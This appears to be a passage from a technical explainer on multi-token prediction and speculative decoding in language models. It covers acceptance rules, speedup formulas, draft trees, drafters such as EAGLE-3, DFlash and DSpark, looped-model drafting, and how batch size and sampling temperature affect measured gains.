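Soft-MTP has the highest average accuracy, even though next-token training is better on text like the training data. About three quarters of its lead over next-token training comes from one test, OpenBookQA, where the score rose from 27.2 to 30.6. The lead on MATH-500 is one problem out of 500. The HumanEval lead is larger, at eight problems out of 164, but Teoh used test scores to choose the sampling temperature for each programming result. Soft-MTP also made the extra heads' drafts slightly more likely to pass the check.

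Direct matching and Soft-MTP send the same gradient to the heads and trunk and differ only at the unembedding matrix, which Soft-MTP still trains on the true tokens. Direct matching can lower its loss by making this matrix less sensitive to differences between the heads' vectors, without improving the vectors. Teoh measured the matrix's effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions in which it separates vectors. It was 496 after next-token training, 437 with Soft-MTP, 321 with direct matching and 131 with standard multi-token training. This suggests that the residual also distorts the matrix that the next-token head uses.

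Soft-MTP takes no more compute than standard multi-token training, but both take more than next-token training. At 1.2 billion parameters, the three chained modules raised the number of operations per training token by 26%, from 8.16 to 10.28 billion, and reduced the number of tokens processed per second by 21%. All the models in the comparison trained on the same 31.5 billion tokens. With the extra compute, the next-token model could have trained on about a quarter more text, which might have erased Soft-MTP's small lead in average accuracy.

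The extra losses also had a large total weight, λ = 1, whereas DeepSeek used 0.3 and later 0.1. Teoh varied the weight from 0.25 to 1 and the lookahead from four to nine in 332-million-parameter models trained on 7.3 billion tokens. Soft-MTP had lower next-token and multi-token losses than the standard method in every case, but lowering the weight also reduced the harm from standard training, so Soft-MTP may have less harm to remove at DeepSeek's weights. DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, about 470 times as many as Teoh's largest model, so it is uncertain whether the same gains would appear at that scale.

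## Measured effects on decoding speed

With extra predictions, measured decoding speed ranges from slower than ordinary decoding to more than seven times as fast. The effect depends mainly on how well the drafted tokens match the tokens the full model would choose and on how busy the hardware already is.

### Drafting and checking

vLLM (2026), the project behind a widely used program for serving language models, illustrates one round of speculative decoding with the prompt "The weather today is":

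1. A fast drafter proposes several tokens, in this case "sunny", "and", "warm" and "outside".
2. The full model processes all four drafts in one pass, which gives its own prediction at every position.
3. The program goes through the drafts from left to right and keeps "sunny" and "and", which match the full model's choices.
4. At the third position the full model chooses "clear", so the program puts "clear" in place of "warm". It discards "outside", because the drafter chose that word to follow "warm".

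This pass produced three tokens. If all four drafts had matched, it would have produced five, since the full model also predicts the token after the last draft. In the worst case a pass produces one token, as in ordinary decoding, and the drafting time is lost.

Comparing tokens is enough for greedy decoding. With sampling, the full model has a whole distribution p at each position, and the drafter draws its token x from a different distribution q. Suleymanzade, McLeish and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Models are Fast Multi-Token Predictors*, give the standard rule, which keeps the draft with probability

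$$\min\left(1, \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right)$$

If the program rejects the draft, it samples a replacement from max(0, p − q), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Here is the rule applied to the four-word example from Jurafsky and Martin, with an invented drafter that is too fond of "all":

| Token | Full model, p | Drafter, q | Drafted and kept | Added as replacement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
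| all | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0 | 0.44 |
| the | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| your | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| that | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 |

The probability of drafting x and keeping it is q(x) · min(1, p(x)/q(x)), which is the smaller of p(x) and q(x). The draft is rejected with the remaining probability, which equals the sum of max(0, p(x) − q(x)) over the vocabulary, so the replacement step adds exactly max(0, p(x) − q(x)) to the probability of each token x. The two parts sum to p(x) for any drafter. Later drafts go through the same rule given the tokens already kept, so by the chain rule whole texts also keep their original probabilities, and a poor drafter slows decoding without lowering the quality of the text.

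The probability of keeping a draft is the overlap between the two distributions, the sum of min(p, q), which is 0.82 in the table. *DSpark* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains with a loss that gives the distance between p and q nine times the weight of the ordinary cross-entropy, because reducing this distance directly raises the acceptance rate.

The guarantee assumes exact arithmetic. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Decoding*, found that speculative and ordinary decoding produced slightly different outputs even when both were greedy. Changing only the batch size had a similar effect. Without any drafts, the average length of answers to the same chat prompts ranged from 674 to 737 tokens across batch sizes. Speculative decoding did not make answers consistently longer or shorter. The researchers attribute the differences to rounding, which depends on how the GPU arranges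 its calculations.

### How many tokens to draft

Suppose the drafter proposes k tokens and each passes the check with probability a, provided that all earlier ones have passed. The first draft survives with probability a, the second with probability a², and so on. Adding the token that the full model always supplies gives the expected number of tokens per check:

$$1 + a + a^2 + \dots + a^k = \frac{1-a^{k+1}}{1-a}$$

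With an acceptance rate of a = 0.8 and a draft of k = 3 tokens, each verification step produces an average of 2.95 tokens, for an accepted length of 1.95. Longer drafts can't raise this average above 1/(1 − a), which is five tokens at this acceptance rate.

Drafting also takes time. If each drafted token takes a fraction c of the time of a full pass, and checking k drafts takes no longer than an ordinary pass, the speedup is

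$$\frac{1-a^{k+1}}{(1-a)(1+kc)}$$

Liu and colleagues measured c for small language models used as drafters. A 1-billion-parameter model took 12.5% as long per pass as the 70-billion-parameter Llama model it drafted for. For a 0.6-billion-parameter model drafting for one with 8 billion, they estimate 37.5%. With a = 0.8, the formula gives:

| Drafted tokens, k | Tokens per check | Speedup, c = 0.125 | Speedup, c = 0.375 |
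|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | 1.60 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 2.44 | 1.95 | 1.39 |
| 3 | 2.95 | 2.15 | 1.39 |
| 5 | 3.69 | 2.27 | 1.28 |
| 10 | 4.57 | 2.03 | 0.96 |
| 15 | 4.86 | 1.69 | 0.73 |

Lengthening the draft eventually stops increasing decoding speed because the tenth token takes as long to draft as the first but has only an 11% chance of being accepted. Drafting time also explains why, on grade-school mathematics, the smaller pair of models gained much less speed than the larger pair despite a higher acceptance rate (81% compared with 75%).

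Parallel heads and masks produce all their drafts at once, so their drafting time hardly depends on k. Their speedup is limited mainly by the acceptance rate at distant positions and the time the check takes. Parallel Token Prediction, Soft-MTP and the circuits described earlier all make drafts more likely to pass.

The formula also uses a single acceptance rate for every position, but in multi-token models the rate often varies by position. GLM-4.5-Air, a mixture-of-experts model with 106 billion parameters, has a built-in module for drafting. On difficult science questions, Liu and colleagues measured acceptance rates of 0.92, 0.68 and 0.38 for its first, second and third drafted tokens. The public version of the model includes only the first module, so the decoding program has to use it repeatedly, including for distances it was hardly trained on.

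### Draft trees

A drafter can propose several candidates for the same position in case its first choice is wrong. The candidates and their continuations form a tree, and an attention mask lets each token attend only to the text so far and to its own ancestors. The full model can then check every branch in one pass, and the program keeps the longest branch that agrees with the full model. Branches that start with the same tokens share the computation for those tokens.

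If every token has b possible successors, a complete tree of depth k contains b + b² + … + b^k tokens. With b = 4 and k = 3, that is 84 tokens, so practical trees keep only the most promising branches. The largest tree that Liu and colleagues tested had 21 tokens and a depth of three, so it covered at most 21 of the 3.3 × 10¹³ possible three-token continuations for a vocabulary of 32,000. A tree this small can be useful only because a few continuations usually hold most of the probability.

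They compared it with a plain chain of three drafts on H100 GPUs, using drafters from the EAGLE family. For Qwen3-8B on grade-school mathematics, the tree raised the number of tokens per check from 2.25 to 2.92, and the speedup for a single user from 1.65 to 1.85. But only 9.5% of the drafted tokens passed the check, compared with 41.5% for the chain. At a batch size of 64, decoding with the tree was slower than ordinary decoding on every kind of text tested, while the chain was still faster. (The chain and the trees used different attention software, which may account for some of the difference.)

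### Speedups from built-in heads

The 7-billion-parameter code model of Gloeckle and colleagues generated code 3.0 times as fast with its three extra heads as with the next-token head alone. On average, 2.5 of the three drafted tokens passed each greedy check, which implies an acceptance rate of about 0.91 for each drafted token once those before it were accepted. Each pass therefore produced an average of 3.5 tokens, but the speedup was smaller because the extra heads and the longer check took time. On natural language, the speedup was 2.7.

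Gloeckle and colleagues' byte-level model with n = 8 ran 6.4 times as fast as the same model writing one byte at a time. That baseline is slow because a text has about 2.7 times as many bytes as word pieces. The researchers estimate that the accelerated byte model would be nearly twice as fast as an ordinary word-piece model.

DeepSeek-V3 has one extra module, and DeepSeek's technical report gives an acceptance rate of 85% to 90% across topics and 1.8 times as many tokens per second. With a single draft, the expected speedup is at most 1 plus the acceptance rate, or 1.85 to 1.90 here, so drafting and checking took very little extra time.

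In newer measurements, the gain from the same technique varies widely between setups. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 1.6T · Speculative Decoding* compares the model with and without its built-in module on AMD's MI300X. At 9 tokens per second per user, the module raised throughput from 243 to 370 tokens per second per GPU and cut the cost of a million tokens from $1.27 to $0.83. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Speculative Decoding* shows no such gain for the older DeepSeek R1 on the MI325X. At 50 tokens per second per user, throughput was 219 tokens per second per GPU with the module and 226 without it, and at 60 the two were practically equal.

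AdaMTP trains its heads only on targets up to the next jump in uncertainty, and Cui and colleagues report that these heads decode faster than ordinary multi-token heads. By default, the heads always draft the full number of tokens and arrange the candidates in a tree. In an adaptive mode, they stop drafting where the uncertainty rises sharply from one predicted token to the next. Cui and colleagues expect stopping early to help little for a single user, since checking a few drafts that will be rejected adds almost no time, but to help much more in large batches.

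### EAGLE-3, DFlash and DSpark

Several of the strongest drafters are separate networks trained for one specific full model. They take that model's hidden vectors as input, so they don't have to compute a representation of the text from scratch.

EAGLE-3 drafts one token at a time, and each prediction depends on the tokens already drafted. This captures the dependencies between tokens, but every token adds to the drafting time, so the draft network has to be shallow. Cheng and colleagues used a single transformer layer.

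DFlash drafts a whole block of tokens in one pass. Its input is the last token the full model produced, followed by mask tokens. DFlash also combines hidden vectors from several of the full model's layers and feeds the result into every layer of the drafter as additional context. Positions in the block can attend to each other in both directions, but the drafter still chooses each token separately, so it can propose mismatched pairs such as "New Angeles". According to *DFlash* (2026), using diffusion only for drafting keeps diffusion's speed and avoids the loss of quality that occurs when diffusion models write the final text.

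DSpark adds a small correction to DFlash's separate predictions. If U_k is the list of logits for position k, the probability of token v becomes

$$p_k(v \mid x_{k-1}) \propto \exp\big(U_k(v) + B(x_{k-1}, v)\big)$$

where B is a table of bonuses and penalties for pairs of neighbouring tokens. Once the program has drawn "New", the table can raise the logit of "York" and lower that of "Angeles". A full table for a vocabulary of 100,000 would have 10 billion entries. DSpark represents it as the product of a V-by-256 matrix and a 256-by-V matrix, which together have 51 million. The correction looks back only one token, but a version that remembers the whole block was only marginally better.

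Cheng and colleagues trained all three drafters on the same data and had each propose seven tokens, with sampling at a temperature of 1. The table gives the tokens per check, including the one that the full model supplies:

| Full model | Text | EAGLE-3 | DFlash | DSpark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | School mathematics | 5.30 | 5.33 | 6.17 |
| Qwen3-8B | Programming | 4.33 | 4.64 | 5.52 |
| Qwen3-8B | Chat | 2.66 | 3.11 | 3.72 |
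| Gemma 4 12B | School mathematics | 5.87 | 5.45 | 6.05 |
| Gemma 4 12B | Programming | 5.37 | 4.95 | 5.64 |
| Gemma 4 12B | Chat | 3.19 | 2.98 | 3.49 |

DFlash can beat EAGLE-3 despite ignoring the dependencies between tokens because its drafter is deeper. It can use five layers because it runs them only once per block. The first drafted token matters most, since rejecting it discards everything after it. In chats with Qwen3-4B, that token was accepted 72% of the time for DFlash and 53% for EAGLE-3. By the last position, DFlash's acceptance rate had fallen to 63% and EAGLE-3's had risen to 74%, counting only cases where all earlier tokens had been accepted. A DSpark drafter with only two layers did better than DFlash with five, which suggests that some dependence between drafted tokens helps more than extra depth.

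These figures are token counts, not speeds, and they leave out built-in modules. The best speed comparison with a built-in module comes from DeepSeek's own servers. DeepSeek-V4 first used its built-in module to draft only one token, because always drafting three or five lowered total throughput when many people were using the service. Two weeks after the preview release, DSpark, which drafts up to five tokens, replaced the module. At the same total throughput, each user then received text 60% to 85% faster from the smaller V4-Flash and 57% to 78% faster from V4-Pro. DSpark also adjusts how many drafted tokens it checks, so the speedup can't be attributed to the drafter alone.

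In August 2026 vLLM tested built-in modules, EAGLE-3, DFlash and DSpark on AMD's MI300X and MI355X GPUs. It found that their effect on throughput varied with the model, the particular trained drafter, the draft length and the type of text. A developer choosing between them would have to test them on the intended workload.

### Drafting with one loop of a looped model

Looped models run each token through the same block of layers several times. A single loop uses all of the block's weights, so it can serve as an unusually good drafter without extra memory. Floodgates, the method of Suleymanzade and colleagues, appends mask tokens to the text and runs one loop over them, with small low-rank adapters active only during drafting, much as in the method of Samragh and colleagues. The masks attend to the vectors that the last loop stored for the earlier text, so the one-loop draft can build on the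 results of all the loops. The model then runs every loop to check the draft.

On models with four loops, one drafting pass takes about a quarter of the time of an ordinary step. This is slower than using a separate drafter, but the drafts are better. Suleymanzade and colleagues trained a DFlash drafter on the same data for Ouro 1.4B, a four-loop model. On grade-school mathematics, the DFlash drafter produced 5.1 tokens per check and a 4.3-fold speedup, compared with 7.6 tokens per check and a 5.5-fold speedup when a single loop did the drafting.

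On models with 32 loops, each loop takes so little compute that Floodgates uses 24 extra loops to refine a longer draft. Average speedups reached 7.5 times on an A100 with one user and greedy decoding. Recurrent Llama 3.2 produced 28.5 tokens per check on competition mathematics but became only 7.0 times as fast, so each round took about four times as long as an ordinary step. The extra loops alone would make a round about 1.8 times as long, and the rest of the added time probably comes from processing and scoring a long draft on every pass.

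All of these speedups are relative to the looped model's own ordinary decoding, which is slow because every token needs 4 or 32 loops. The accelerated model is not necessarily seven times as fast as a conventional model of similar quality. *Meet the Future Halfway* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports average speedups of 3.75 to 7.97 times for looped models with a method that requires no training. It also uses greedy decoding but has a different baseline program, so the figures don't show which method is faster.

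### Where the gains shrink

Large batches leave less idle capacity for checking drafts, and the measured speedups fall accordingly:

| Drafter and model | Text | Hardware | Speedup for one user | Speedup in a larger batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAGLE, Llama 3.1 8B | School mathematics | One H100 | 1.73 | 1.21 at 128 |
| EAGLE, Llama 3 70B | Chat | Four H100s | 1.96 | 1.72 at 32 |
| EAGLE-3 with a 21-token tree, Qwen3-8B | School mathematics | One H100 | 1.85 | Below 1 at 64 |
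| Floodgates, Ouro 1.4B | School mathematics | One A100 | 5.04 | 2.1 at the largest batch that fits |

The first three rows come from Liu and colleagues and the last from Suleymanzade and colleagues. *AgentSpec* (2026) found a sharper drop in speedup for a coding agent running on Qwen3-8B. With EAGLE-3, the agent ran more than 2.5 times as fast as with ordinary decoding at a batch size of one, but slower once the maximum batch size exceeded 32.

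Speedup does not always fall as batch size grows. *Efficient Speculative Decoding for Llama at Scale* (2025) reports that EAGLE's speedup fell with batch size for Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters, but rose for Llama 3.1 8B. Long texts may partly explain the rise, because reading the stored results for earlier tokens can keep decoding limited by memory even at large batch sizes.

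*DScale* (2026) measured DFlash with 16 simultaneous requests on an A100 and found that the full model's checks took 83.3% of the GPU's computing time, while drafting took only 10.9%. It therefore makes sense to check fewer drafts when a server is busy. DSpark estimates the probability that each draft will pass, and multiplies these estimates to get the chance that a draft and all those before it will pass. Its scheduler ranks the drafts of all current requests by this chance and checks as many as will maximize the expected number of tokens per second. On DeepSeek's servers, it checked four to six tokens per request under moderate load and fewer under heavy load. A similar scheduler in Floodgates raised throughput at the largest batch size by 19% for Ouro 1.4B and 54% for Recurrent Llama 3.2, compared with checking every draft.

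Such a scheduler can bias the text through its choice of which drafts to check. In the four-word example above, suppose the program checked a draft only if it was "all" and otherwise let the full model sample the token. Accepted drafts would produce "all" 44% of the time, and the full model's own samples would add another 18%, so the word would appear 62% of the time instead of 44%. The decision to check a draft must therefore not depend on that draft or on anything computed from it. DSpark meets this condition by setting the total number of drafts to check from estimates made two steps earlier.

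Unpredictable text reduces the gains even for a single user. In the comparison of drafters above, chat yielded about half to two thirds as many tokens per check as mathematics or programming. Repetitive text is much easier to draft. When a model edits code, most of the output is already in the prompt, so a program can draft well without a neural network by looking up recent phrases and copying what followed them. In Liu and colleagues' tests on such requests, copying five tokens at a time gave up to twice the speedup of EAGLE or EAGLE-3.

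Sampling at a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely, also reduces the speedup. If "all" is the most likely token, with a probability of 0.44, a greedy check always accepts it. Under sampling, a drafter that always proposes "all" would pass 44% of the time, and a drafter that samples its proposals would pass every time only if its distribution matched the model's exactly. For Recurrent Llama 3.2, the number of tokens accepted per check fell from 28.5 with greedy decoding to 11.0 with sampling at a temperature of 1, and the speedup on competition mathematics fell from 7.0 to 4.7. Suleymanzade and colleagues' method was the fastest in every greedy test on their five non-reasoning models, but in only 16 of 24 sampling tests. An older method that drafts one token per loop was fastest in the other eight.

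### Sampling for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes many answers, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Writing the answers can take much of the total time. If it takes 70% of each training step, doubling its speed makes the whole step about 1.5 times as fast.

The exact acceptance rule is useful here because training methods usually assume that the answers come from the model's own distribution. The workload also suits speculative decoding in that each batch shrinks as the short answers finish, which leaves the GPU working on a few very long answers with most of its capacity idle. Cheng and colleagues mention this long tail as one of the situations that keep batches small in practice.

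Two things tend to reduce the speedup in reinforcement learning. Training keeps changing the full model, so a drafter matches it less and less well unless the drafter is trained too, and the answers have to be sampled at a fairly high temperature to be varied. The closest measurements among these studies are for ordinary use of reasoning models. On long answers to mathematics and science questions, Liu and colleagues found speedups of 1.64 to 1.80 with EAGLE-3 for Qwen3-8B, and 1.3 to 1.8 with the built-in module of GLM-4.5-Air. They used greedy decoding, so the gains in reinforcement learning could well be smaller.

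### Decoding without a check

A multi-token model can also skip the check and output its predictions directly. This can produce wrong text, especially when the model outputs many tokens at once, so Samragh and colleagues added a check to their method. The relaxed checks described earlier are a compromise between a strict check and no check.

Kirchenbauer, Hans and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Token Prediction via Self-Distillation*, train a model specifically to do without a check. They start with two copies of a finished model, a student and a frozen teacher:

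1. The student reads a text followed by k − 1 mask tokens, and outputs its most likely token at each of k positions in one pass.
2. The teacher reads the same text followed by the student's tokens, and gives its own most likely token at each position.
3. Training makes the teacher's tokens more likely in the student's predictions.

The targets depend on the student's own output. If the student generates "New Angeles", the teacher predicts the second token from "New" and gives "York" as the target. Training on real text would pull the second position towards both "York" and "Angeles", whereas this method lets the student settle on one of the two cities. The method works only if the student outputs its most likely tokens, because sampling each position separately could still mix the two names. It therefore loses some of the variety of ordinary sampling.

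During generation, the student keeps its predictions from left to right as long as each one's probability is above a threshold. With a threshold of 90%, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model produced more than three tokens per pass on grade-school mathematics and lost less than 3% in accuracy. Qwen3-4B lost 7% at about the same speed. Lower thresholds produced up to five tokens per pass but reduced accuracy further. Gains were smaller on open-ended tasks such as summarizing news.

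These losses are relative to the same trained model writing one token at a time, so they leave out any change in accuracy from the training that converted the original model. Tokens per pass also overstate the gain in speed. In a test with real serving software, always outputting three tokens per pass made the Llama model about as fast as EAGLE-3 did, but the version with a threshold lost much of its advantage when many requests arrived at once. EAGLE-3 reaches that speed without changing the full model's output distribution. Unchecked decoding is therefore attractive mainly because it is simpler, with no separate drafter or checking procedure.
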